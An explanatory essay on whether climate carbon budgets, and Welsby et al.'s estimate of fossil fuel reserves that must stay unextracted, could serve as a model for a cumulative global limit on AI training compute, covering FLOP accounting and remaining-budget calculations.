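# Carbon Budgets as a Model for a Global Limit on AI Training Compute

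## The two quantities being compared

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit before global warming passes a chosen limit, such as 1.5 °C above late nineteenth-century temperatures. Climate scientists estimate the budget, and governments and courts use it to check whether national plans are consistent with it. Burning all the known oil, gas and coal would release far more carbon dioxide than the budget allows, so staying within the budget means leaving some of that fuel in the ground. *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5 °C world* (Welsby, Price, Pye and Ekins, 2021) estimates that share at nearly 60 per cent of oil and gas and 90 per cent of coal.

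The computation used to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also be counted. A leading system takes an enormous amount, and according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, that amount grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Some researchers expect more capable systems to bring catastrophic risks, and several have proposed international limits on this computation. One option is a budget modeled on carbon budgets. It would be based on an estimate of how much more computation the world can safely use to train the most capable systems. That amount would be divided among countries and companies, and such training would stop when it ran out.

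### Why carbon dioxide has a budget

A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide the world emits in a year. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the carbon dioxide that has built up in the air. For some pollutants, the quantity to control is the flow. Methane breaks down in the atmosphere in about a decade, so if the world emits the same amount every year, its concentration levels off and the warming it causes roughly does too.

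Oceans and plants take up about half of the carbon dioxide people emit, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, and each year's emissions add to what remains from earlier years. Peak warming therefore depends almost in proportion on the total people have ever emitted, and hardly at all on when they emitted it. Emitting 40 billion tonnes a year for ten years causes the same warming as emitting 20 billion tonnes a year for twenty years, because both add up to 400 billion tonnes. Halving the yearly rate delays warming but doesn't stop it unless emissions keep falling to net zero.

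This is why climate scientists work with a running total. The *remaining carbon budget* is the net carbon dioxide that the world can still emit from a stated date while keeping warming below a stated limit with a stated probability. Scientists calculate it by dividing the warming left before the limit by the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide, with some corrections. Changing the date, the limit or the probability changes the budget.

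Fossil fuel is a stock because burning it uses it up. *Reserves* are the deposits proven to be recoverable with current technology at current prices. *Resources* include reserves and everything else that is technically recoverable. Oil that costs $120 a barrel to extract but sells for $70 is a resource, not a reserve. If the price rises to $130, the same oil can become a reserve without any new discovery. *Unextractable reserves* are the part of reserves that must stay in the ground, regardless of how it would be used, for the world to stay within a carbon budget.

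### How to count the computation in a training run

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. For a language model, the training software starts with random values. It then predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats these steps over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months.

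Computers train AI models by adding and multiplying decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, and a model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. When a developer doesn't publish the total, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, estimates it using two main methods.

One is to count the operations. In a typical language model each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP, and working out the corrections takes about 4 more. An illustrative model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text then needs

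6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

that is, a 6 followed by 25 zeros. The other method starts from the machines. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 20,000 of them work for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35 per cent of their full speed, they perform

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

so this could be the same run, estimated from the hardware.

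Operations per second, or *FLOP/s*, is a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the computation in a run to the distance a car travels; FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Published work uses "compute" for both, so readers have to check the unit each time. A stock of chips has a speed but no fixed number of FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. (The "H100-equivalent" of a mixture of chips is the number of H100s with the same total speed.) The 2025 fleet comes to about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If all of it could work on the illustrative run at the same 35 per cent utilisation, it would finish in about 28 hours and could then start another.

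OpenAI's chips also perform *inference*, which means running a trained model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a question and answer of 750 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP with a model of half a trillion parameters, which an H100 at full speed could perform in under a second. It also cites a figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day for OpenAI. At that rate, inference would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, and after about a month it would have used as much computation as training the illustrative model. A limit on training covers only some of what the chips do, so whoever enforces it has to be able to tell training from inference. Carbon accounting has no such division, because a tonne from a power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car.

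There is also no agreed standard for what counts as training, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* acknowledges. Most estimates cover only the final run of *pre-training*, the long first stage on general data. They leave out test runs and later *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The European Union's AI Act uses a broader measure, a "cumulative" amount that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The word "cumulative" can mislead readers who come from climate policy, because here it means the total for one model, not for the world.

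The difference matters for a budget because adding up figures designed to measure individual models gives the wrong total. Under the definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length case for barring the most powerful AI, a fine-tuned model's figure includes the computation used to train the model it started from. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes five fine-tuned versions with 10²⁴ FLOP each. Each version is counted at 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the six models add up to 3.65 × 10²⁶, although the chips performed only 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The definition also excludes trial models that the developer discards on human judgment. Both choices are reasonable for judging how capable the surviving model is. A global total would have to count every operation once, including those in the failed trials, much as a carbon inventory counts fuel regardless of what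 burning it achieved.

### Three kinds of limit

A *per-run ceiling* is a limit on the training compute of any single model. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer may train twenty models with 10²⁷ FLOP each but may not train one with 2 × 10²⁷. Nearly all existing proposals that give numbers are of this kind. The cap in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is global in that it applies everywhere, but it limits each model separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, lists the thresholds in eight proposals. Four of them give figures, and these prohibit training outright above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the four also prohibit computing above a certain speed, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in the stricter case. A speed limit makes a run take longer but does not limit its total compute,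 since a computer working steadily at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three years. The survey has no category for a limit on the combined compute of all runs.

A ceiling on the compute used in each training run does not limit the number of runs, and that number is rising. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. All of them could be legal under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP.

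A *limit on yearly growth* lets the permitted size of a training run rise on a schedule. One proposal, patterned on the 2 °C climate target, uses a limit of 58 per cent a year. If the largest run this year uses 10²⁷ FLOP, next year's may use up to 1.58 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the permitted size passes 10²⁸ after about five years and 10²⁹ after about ten. Such a limit postpones each level of computation to a known date but never requires training to stop.

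A *cumulative compute budget* limits the total compute that everyone uses for *frontier training* from a stated date, where frontier training means training aimed at models at least as capable as the best that exist. A budget of 10²⁸ FLOP from 1 January 2027 would let the world train ten models with 10²⁷ FLOP each, a hundred with 10²⁶, or one with 10²⁸, after which frontier training would have to stop. Of the three limits, only this one has the form of a carbon budget. On its own, it permits either the hundred smaller models or the single large one, whereas a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP per model would forbid only the large one.

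Some schemes are called budgets but limit a flow. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) discusses a FLOP budget that regulators could reset at regular intervals. If the resets continue indefinitely, total compute can keep growing. The European Union's carbon market also has yearly caps, but they decline on a schedule, so the total allowances approach a finite sum.

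### The question, and who has asked it

Welsby and his colleagues needed four things before they could say how much fuel must stay in the ground:

1. a harm proportional to a running total, which warming is, to a good approximation;
2. a limit on that harm, which governments had already named when they wrote 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement;
3. an inventory of a finite stock, in their case the world's oil, gas and coal by region and cost of extraction;
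4. a rule for deciding which parts of the stock go unused, which they took from a model that looks for the cheapest way to meet the world's energy needs within the budget.

The question is whether training compute supplies all four, and, where one is missing, whether some substitute can do its work.

People who apply carbon policy to AI have mostly borrowed the market without the science behind it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits under a cap on the computation used for high-stakes training runs in each period, and also warns that "compute is not harm". Bornstein and Bedi would issue yearly allowances in FLOP, but only for inference, to lower emissions and give small companies and universities a better chance. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) proposes personal and institutional "compute budgets",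 also for environmental reasons.

The most detailed scheme that addresses catastrophic risk is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The countries in the agreement cap their production of robots and computing hardware and trade permits for it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, gives the cap as fourfold growth a year, while Rodriguez and Cox give it as one doubling a year. Under either figure, the cap limits growth in machines, whose speeds can be added together, but sets no final total for the FLOP they perform.

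*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned web page, is closer to a carbon budget because it would set a global limit first and then divide it into shares. It would budget "delegation risk", the risk that comes with handing tasks to AI systems, in dollars per month. Budgeting the harm directly avoids having to show that harm rises with computation. But no instrument can measure delegation risk, and according to the page, measuring it would take subjective assessment and expert judgment.

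*Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* belongs to a separate literature on how much of the real carbon budget AI's emissions will use up. That question concerns electricity use and does not depend on whether the models are dangerous.

None of these works estimates how many FLOP the world may still use for frontier training from a stated date, and there appears to be no such estimate elsewhere. Some of the data needed for one is available in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch AI's records of more than 3,700 models. Anyone could add up the training compute in them, allowing for the models that developers never announced and for the double counting described above. The total would show how much compute developers have used so far, which is the counterpart of historical emissions, but it would not show how much more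 would be too much.

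## How a remaining carbon budget is calculated

Climate scientists use past emissions and a ratio called the *transient climate response to cumulative emissions* (TCRE) to calculate a limit on future emissions. The TCRE is the warming caused per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, and the best estimate is 0.45 °C. A compute budget would need a similar ratio for the risk caused per unit of training compute.

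### Why warming follows total emissions

Research groups led by Damon Matthews, Myles Allen and Malte Meinshausen established the relationship in separate studies in 2009. Matthews's group found that the warming per tonne was nearly the same regardless of when the emissions occurred, and estimated it at 0.27 to 0.57 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Allen's group calculated that 3,670 billion tonnes, counted from the start of industrialisation, would most likely cause a peak warming of 2 °C. Meinshausen's group estimated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes between 2000 and 2050 would give a one-in-four chance of passing 2 °C, and that emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would give an even chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted the finding in 2013 and reaffirmed it in 2021.

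No single physical law makes warming proportional to emissions. The relationship holds because several effects nearly cancel.

Carbon dioxide traps heat at particular wavelengths, and the more of it the air already holds, the less heat an extra amount traps. *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the latest annual report from the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, puts the concentration at about 278 parts per million in 1750 and 427.7 in 2026. Since the heat trapped grows with the logarithm of the concentration, another 20 parts per million today has only about two-thirds of the effect it would have had in 1750. On its own, this would make later tonnes less harmful than earlier ones. But as the sea grows warmer and more acidic, it absorbs a smaller share of each new tonne, so later tonnes raise the concentration by more.

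The timing of emissions hardly matters because of a different pair of effects. If emissions stopped tomorrow, the surface would keep warming because the deep ocean is still slowly warming in response to the carbon dioxide already in the air. The ocean would also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would lower the concentration in the air and cool the surface. Over several decades these two effects roughly balance, and the temperature stays about where it was when emissions stopped. Scientists call any remaining change the *zero emissions commitment*. Their best estimate is close to zero, but the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. If it were large, a budget would have to specify when the world emits carbon dioxide as well as how much.

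### The formula

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, recalculate the budget each year with the method the IPCC used in 2021. Leaving out the zero emissions commitment, which drops out at its best estimate, the formula is:

remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − expected warming from other gases and aerosols) ÷ TCRE − emissions since the reference date − Earth-system feedbacks

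The first three terms are in degrees and the last two are in gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes) of carbon dioxide. Dividing by the TCRE converts degrees into gigatonnes.

*Warming so far* is the warming people have caused since 1850–1900, averaged over the latest ten years. Scientists estimate it with statistical methods that separate human influence from volcanoes, changes in the sun and natural swings such as El Niño. The average describes warming at the middle of the decade, which is the reference date. The last step of the calculation subtracts everything the world has emitted since then.

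*Expected warming from other gases and aerosols* covers everything except carbon dioxide. Methane's warming doesn't follow the running total of emissions, so scientists estimate how much the combined effect of methane and the other substances will change by the time carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, and subtract that many degrees before dividing. Aerosols are fine particles, many of which form from the sulphur dioxide in smoke and exhaust. On balance they cool the planet substantially by reflecting sunlight. Forster and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases alone had caused more than 1.5 °C of warming on average over 2016–2025, but cooling from other human influences hid part of it, and some of that hidden warming will appear as the air gets cleaner.

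*Earth-system feedbacks* are releases of greenhouse gases that the other terms miss, such as those from thawing permafrost.

### The estimate for 2026

For the 1.5 °C limit, Forster and colleagues start from human-caused warming of 1.24 °C, the average for 2016–2025, and expect another 0.10 °C from other gases and aerosols. The warming left for carbon dioxide is

1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C.

At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, this corresponds to

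0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 Gt,

counted from the middle of the decade, the start of 2021. Between then and the end of 2025 the world emitted 213 Gt. The allowance for feedbacks is 7 Gt, so about 220 Gt comes off. The inputs as printed leave 136 Gt, and the published budget is 130 Gt from the start of 2026. Rounding is enough to explain the difference, since a change of 0.01 °C in any of the temperatures moves the result by 22 Gt.

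That sensitivity matters more as the limit gets closer. An error of 22 Gt, about half a year of global emissions, is now a sixth of the remaining budget, but it was a much smaller share when the budget was several times larger. No one can measure human-caused warming to a hundredth of a degree. Forster and colleagues estimate it at 1.24 °C, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C.

At the 2025 rate of 42 Gt a year, the world would use up the 130 Gt budget in a little more than three years, early in 2029. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, it would reach 1.5 °C around 2030. The two dates can differ because the budget includes the future effect of other gases and aerosols, which does not follow the same timing as carbon dioxide emissions, and because past emissions may still cause a little more warming or cooling.

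### Probability and other gases

The 130 Gt budget gives the world a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5 °C. That percentage reflects uncertainty in the TCRE. In 2021 the IPCC judged that the TCRE is probably between 0.27 and 0.63 °C per 1,000 Gt, with about a one-in-six chance that it is higher. A better chance of staying below 1.5 °C requires planning for a higher TCRE, and so for a smaller budget. The table gives the budget estimates by Forster and colleagues and the approximate TCRE at which the formula produces each one.

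| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | TCRE (°C per 1,000 Gt) | Budget from the start of 2026 | Years at 42 Gt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.37 | 210 Gt | 5.0 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 130 Gt | 3.1 |
| 67% | 0.53 | 80 Gt | 1.9 |
| 83% | 0.63 | 30 Gt | 0.7 |

Scientists can calculate every row of this table, but the choice between rows is not a scientific one. A government that accepts a two-in-three chance of failure has seven times as much left to emit as one that accepts a one-in-six chance. People who quote a single carbon budget have usually chosen a level of risk without saying so.

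The percentages also don't cover uncertainty about the zero emissions commitment or the climate's response to other gases, and they depend on what governments do about those gases. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by about 20 per cent and sulphur dioxide by about 80 per cent. Depending on how far such cuts succeed, the budget could be about 200 Gt larger or smaller. That is equivalent to only about 0.09 °C of warming, but it is more than the whole 130 Gt budget, so if farmers and gas companies fail to cut methane, the carbon dioxide budget for 1.5 °C could already be gone.

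### Why the estimate changes

In 2021 the IPCC put the budget for an even chance of 1.5 °C at 500 Gt from the start of 2020. The 2026 estimate is 370 Gt lower. About 250 Gt of the fall is carbon dioxide that the world emitted from 2020 to 2025. The rest comes from new knowledge:

- Updated models give aerosols a larger cooling effect, so cleaner air will uncover more warming. This took off around 100 Gt.
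- A newer set of emissions scenarios took off about 10 Gt.
- Higher than expected warming in recent years took off a few tens of gigatonnes.

These figures are approximate and don't add up exactly. Roughly a third of the fall came from revisions to the estimate, which lower emissions would not have prevented.

Revisions can also increase the estimated budget. The estimate was 130 Gt at the start of both 2025 and 2026, although the world emitted about 42 Gt in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that estimated human-caused warming rose less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. This was partly because a new version of one of the main temperature records slightly lowered the estimate of past warming. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, 42 Gt of carbon dioxide causes about 0.02 °C of warming, so lowering the estimate of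 past warming by that amount offsets a year of world emissions in the budget calculation.

Even estimates of past emissions change. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Project now puts historical fossil emissions around 0.3 Gt a year higher than it did a year ago, mostly because new research found that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. Emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes are much harder to estimate. For 2025, Forster and colleagues use a figure of 4.1 Gt, give or take 2.9 Gt.

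A budget is therefore valid only for a particular date and body of evidence. For example, the 580 Gt that Welsby and his colleagues used is an older estimate that starts in 2018. Because the formula has stayed the same since 2021, scientists can trace nearly every gigatonne of the change in the budget to a particular cause.

### A second estimate: 150 Gt

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives the remaining budget for 1.5 °C as 150 Gt. This estimate and the one from Forster and colleagues appear to have different starting dates and to rest on different evidence, so the small difference between them is not necessarily a disagreement.

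The project's scientists calculated their January 2026 figure of 170 Gt by averaging two estimates. One was the IPCC's budget from 2021 minus the emissions since then, which left 250 Gt. The other was the estimate that Forster's group published in 2025 minus that year's emissions, which left 90 Gt. The new figure is consistent with the same method, moved forward a year. Subtracting the 43.3 Gt of emissions that the project expects in 2026 leaves about 207 Gt of the IPCC's budget and about 87 Gt of the 130 Gt that Forster and colleagues now estimate. The average is 147 Gt, which rounds to 150.

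If this is how the project arrived at its number, the figures to compare at the start of 2027 are 150 Gt and 87 Gt, and the true gap is wider than 20 Gt. Most of the difference comes from the IPCC's older estimate, which predates the revision for aerosols and still counts for half of the average. Averaging guards against putting too much weight on one new result, but it also keeps a number that later research has lowered.

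Such disagreements matter more when the limit is closer. For a 2 °C limit, the two estimates that the project averaged for January 2026 were 1,100 Gt and 1,010 Gt, a difference of less than a tenth. For 1.5 °C, one estimate was almost three times the other. This is because the remaining 1.5 °C budget is now comparable in size to the corrections, not because scientists know less about 1.5 °C than about 2 °C.

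### Negative budgets and overshoot

The formula can give a negative budget. The 83 per cent budget was 30 Gt at the start of 2026, and at the projected rate of emissions the world used it up around mid-September. By the end of the year it will be about −13 Gt, unless the next reassessment changes it. Forster and colleagues also obtain negative budgets for high probabilities of staying within low temperature limits when they include the uncertainties that the table leaves out.

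A negative budget means the world has already emitted too much to stay within the limit at the chosen probability. To return to the limit, people would have to take more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in, for instance by growing forests or capturing it with machines and storing it underground. Scientists call the period above the limit *overshoot*. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) reports that a temporary breach of 1.5 °C is now "inevitable". Estimating the budget has not made governments keep to it, and the 43.3 Gt of emissions projected for 2026 would be a record.

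The same ratio gives the size of the repair. Suppose warming peaks at 1.6 °C. Bringing it back to 1.5 °C would take net removals of

0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 Gt,

or about five years of present emissions, in reverse. Present removals are far smaller. According to the Global Carbon Project, methods other than planting and restoring forests remove less carbon dioxide in a year than the world's fossil fuels and cement emit in 30 minutes, which works out at around 2 million tonnes. New forests remove much more, but only enough to offset about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation.

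The calculation also assumes that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide cools the planet by as much as emitting one warms it. This assumption has had little testing at scale. Forster and colleagues consider it likely to hold for small amounts, but in some model studies it holds less well for large ones. A world that overshot its budget by several hundred gigatonnes might therefore remove that amount and still be above the temperature limit.

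## How Welsby et al. found which reserves must stay in the ground

A remaining carbon budget is one number for the whole world and does not by itself determine which oilfields and coal mines should close. In *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5 °C world*, Welsby, Price and colleagues identified which reserves must stay in the ground by combining a budget with an inventory of fossil fuels, their extraction costs, and a computer model that calculates the cheapest energy system within the budget. They classed any reserves still in the ground in 2050 in the model's solution as unextractable.

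### A toy example with three deposits

Suppose the world needs 240 units of energy and has three fossil fuel deposits of 100 units each. It can also buy any amount of clean energy at $10 a unit, and it may emit at most 140 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Deposit | Cost per unit | CO₂ per unit | Saving per tonne of CO₂, compared with clean energy | Units extracted | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
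| Gas | $4 | 1 tonne | $6.00 | 100 | 0% |
| Coal | $3 | 2 tonnes | $3.50 | 20 | 80% |
| Oil sands | $8 | 1.5 tonnes | $1.33 | 0 | 100% |

Without a limit on emissions, buyers would use all the coal and gas and 40 units from the oil sands, emitting 360 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With the limit, the cheapest plan uses each permitted tonne where it saves the most money. Coal costs the least to dig up, but gas saves more per tonne of carbon dioxide, so the plan uses all 100 units of gas first, which emits 100 tonnes. The remaining 40 tonnes allow 20 units of coal, and clean energy supplies the other 120 units. The total cost is $1,660, and 60 per cent of the fuel stays in the ground.

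If clean energy falls to $4.50 a unit, gas saves only 50 cents per tonne and coal saves 75 cents. The cheapest plan then burns 70 units of coal and leaves all the gas. The gas has gone from fully used to unextractable because clean energy got cheaper, with the same deposits and the same emissions limit.

### The budget and the inventory

Welsby and his colleagues used a budget of 580 Gt of carbon dioxide from 2018 onward, which the IPCC had estimated would give a 50 per cent chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. For 2018 they counted reserves of 1,276 billion barrels of oil, 155 trillion cubic metres of gas and 931 billion tonnes of coal. The coal figure is in tonnes of coal equivalent, which measure energy content, because brown coal holds much less energy per tonne than hard coal. Burning the coal reserves alone would release 1,863 Gt, more than three times the budget.

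These reserves are smaller than the usual published figures. For the same year the oil company BP reported 1,735 billion barrels of oil, and most other estimates were also well above 1,276. Welsby and colleagues give several reasons for cutting the totals:

- Venezuela's reported reserves included oil that nobody had yet discovered.
- Canada's rose from 32 to 175 billion barrels between 2009 and 2010 and then hardly changed, although only 21 billion barrels of its oil sands were under active development in 2018.
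- Some Middle Eastern governments report "political reserves", which are volumes that don't meet industry definitions but make a country look rich in oil.
- Russia's official gas figures include fields such as Shtokman, which developers have repeatedly shelved because of the cost.

Geologists have studied fossil fuel reserves for a century, but researchers still need to audit the reported figures before using them in calculations, because the owners who report them often have reasons to exaggerate.

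### Extraction costs

The researchers next worked out how much fuel producers could extract at each price. A *supply-cost curve* shows this by ranking a region's deposits from the cheapest to the most expensive. For gas, they started from a database of individual fields. Where no cost was available, they estimated one statistically from features such as reservoir depth, water depth and field size. They then simplified each curve to three steps, with the cheapest 50 per cent of the fuel at one cost, the next 30 per cent at a higher cost and the last 20 per cent at the highest. They concede that this split is somewhat arbitrary, although it roughly fits the field data they show for the Middle East.

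The cost of proved oil reserves in the model ranges from $11 a barrel in the Middle Eastern members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, to $47 in parts of Central and South America. Arctic oil costs $46 to $97, and oil from mined bitumen, the tar-like material in Canada's oil sands, costs at least $51. Producers also use heat and other energy to turn bitumen into usable crude, so each barrel causes more emissions before anyone burns it, a disadvantage under a carbon budget that its price doesn't reflect.

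The researchers also limited how fast production can rise or fall. After studying more than 950 shale gas wells in the United States, for example, they capped the fall in shale gas output at about 60 per cent in five years. Without such limits, the cheapest plan could involve opening and closing whole oil provinces faster than any company could.

### The TIAM-UCL model

The energy model, TIAM-UCL (the TIMES Integrated Assessment Model at University College London), divides the world into 16 regions and represents the chain from mines and wells through refineries and power stations to vehicles, buildings and factories. Its users specify how much heating, travel and industrial output people will want, based on projections of population and income. Welsby et al. assumed a world population of 9.2 billion in 2050.

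In simplified form, the model solves this problem:

minimise: the sum over all years of (cost of the energy system in year *t*) ÷ 1.035^(*t* − 2018)

subject to:

- energy supply meets demand in every region and period;
- new technology and fuel production grow or shrink no faster than the limits allow;
- total net carbon dioxide emissions from 2018 stay within 580 Gt.

Dividing by powers of 1.035 discounts future costs at 3.5 per cent a year. Discounted to 2018, a cost of $100 in 2050 counts as about $33, and the same cost in 2100 counts as about $6. The choice of 2018 as the starting year doesn't affect which plan is cheapest. Discounting favours plans that postpone costs, including the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air late in the century.

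The growth limits matter as much as the prices. In the model, solar and wind capacity can grow by up to 30 per cent a year, in line with solar's recent growth. Equipment to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground becomes available in 2030, and its capacity can then grow by up to 5 per cent a year.

### The results for 2050

The unextractable share comes from a short calculation that the researchers did after running the model:

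unextractable share = 1 − (production from proved reserves, 2018 to 2050) ÷ (proved reserves in 2018)

For oil, the model's cheapest plan extracts 536 billion barrels from proved reserves, so the share is 1 − 536 ÷ 1,276, or 58 per cent. These are the corrected results:

| Fuel | Reserves in 2018 | Still in the ground in 2050 | Share in 2050 | Share in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,276 | 740 | 58% | 42% |
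| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | 155 | 87 | 56% | 47% |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 931 | 826 | 89% | 88% |

The plan produces 748 billion barrels of oil by 2050. Of these, 212 billion come from deposits that were not yet reserves in 2018, partly because the limits on growth and decline prevent producers from drawing only on reserves. Producers in this plan keep developing new oil while leaving more than half of proved reserves untouched. Of the larger stock of resources, 81 per cent of oil, 86 per cent of gas and 97 per cent of coal stay in the ground.

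The percentages depend heavily on the inventory. Suppose BP's figure of 1,735 billion barrels for oil reserves were correct and the world still produced 748 billion barrels. The unextractable share would be 69 per cent if 536 billion of the barrels produced came from reserves and 57 per cent if all of them did, though the climate would be the same in both cases. A compute version of the equation would replace reserves with the FLOP that existing chips can still perform, and its result would depend just as much on who compiled the inventory and by what rules.

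### The accounting error

The paper originally gave the unextractable share of gas as 59 per cent. *Author Correction* (Welsby, Price and colleagues, 2022) lowered the figure to 56 per cent. The researchers had made a mistake after the model run, when they sorted production into gas from reserves and gas from elsewhere.

US shale gas shows the error. Proved reserves in 2018 were 5 trillion cubic metres, and the model had the United States producing 6 trillion between 2018 and 2050. Reserves could supply 5 trillion of that, and the other 1 trillion had to come from the wider resource base. But the researchers' spreadsheet started in 2010 and subtracted the 3.1 trillion produced between 2010 and 2018 from the 2018 reserves, which already excluded that gas. As a result, only 1.9 trillion appeared to be available from reserves, and the spreadsheet assigned the other 4.1 trillion to the wider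 resource base.

Once smaller corrections for other kinds of gas were included, the unextractable share of US gas reserves fell from 52 to 24 per cent, and Canada's fell from 81 to 56 per cent. Some news coverage from 2021 still has the old numbers. For example, Scientific American's *Abandoning 60 Percent of Global Oil and Gas Might Limit Warming* gives 52 per cent for US gas.

The correction did not change the model's production path. In both versions, US gas output falls by about 8 per cent a year and the world burns the same amount of gas. The unextractable share of US gas fell by more than half because the researchers changed how they labelled the gas, which is a reason to look at production as well as at that share.

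### Differences between regions

Canada leaves 83 per cent of its oil reserves in the ground, the Middle East 62 per cent and the former Soviet states 38 per cent. *Limiting fossil fuel extraction to keep global warming below 1.5° C target* (2021), a University College London press release, attributes such differences to extraction costs, the carbon intensity of production and the cost of alternatives to fossil fuels.

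Canada's share is high because its oil sands are expensive and carbon-intensive, like those in the toy example. The Middle East's share is 62 per cent, even though its oil is the cheapest in the world, because its reserves are so large. They hold 664 billion barrels, almost as much as the whole world uses in the model between 2018 and 2050, and other regions go on producing too. The Middle East leaves about 410 billion barrels in the ground, more than half of the world's unextractable oil, while Canada leaves about 43 billion.

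A country with a low unextractable share may still have to cut production sharply. The United States leaves only 24 per cent of its gas reserves in the ground, but its gas production falls by 90 per cent, according to UKERC's *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5°C world* (2021), a summary of the study. US gas reserves are small compared with current output, so companies can extract most of them even while they shut the industry down.

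Welsby et al. found that no undeveloped Arctic oil or gas is extracted in any region, because producers have enough cheaper fuel elsewhere to supply everything the carbon budget allows.

### After 2050

"Unextractable" here means not extracted by 2050. In the model, companies keep producing oil and gas after that date, and the share of oil left in the ground falls from 58 per cent in 2050 to 42 per cent in 2100. For gas it falls from 56 to 47 per cent, and for coal it hardly changes.

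Much of this later oil and gas is never burned. Factories use it as *feedstock*, the raw material for products such as plastics and asphalt, and most of the carbon stays in the product instead of entering the air. Feedstock makes up about 65 per cent of oil use throughout the second half of the century. For gas it rises from about 5 per cent in 2050 to a peak of 90 per cent in 2080. This is a reason to prefer "unextractable" to the more common "unburnable", since the amount extracted can change without a similar change in the amount burned. If manufacturers found another source of carbon for plastics, more oil could stay in the ground with little effect on the carbon budget.

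Producers in the model can also keep extracting because carbon dioxide is removed from the air on a large scale. The main method is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which involves growing plants, burning them for energy, and capturing the carbon dioxide and storing it underground. BECCS captures 287 Gt between 2025 and 2100, about half the entire budget. Because the budget limits net emissions, each tonne removed allows another tonne to be emitted.

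An average of nearly 4 Gt a year is close to 2,000 times what people now remove by all methods other than planting and restoring forests. Welsby and his colleagues acknowledge huge uncertainty about whether anyone can build removal on this scale. They think their estimates of the unextractable shares are probably too low, both because of this uncertainty and because the budget gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

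### How far the results change with the assumptions

The researchers ran four other cases with the same budget:

| Case | Oil left in 2050 | Gas left in 2050 | Coal left in 2050 | BECCS removal, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 58% | 56% | 89% | 287 Gt |
| Slower growth of carbon capture | 58% | 57% | 89% | 273 Gt |
| Faster growth of carbon capture | 58% | 55% | 88% | 278 Gt |
| More biomass | 55% | 53% | 87% | 508 Gt |
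| Lower demand for flights and chemicals | 58% | 55% | 88% | 282 Gt |

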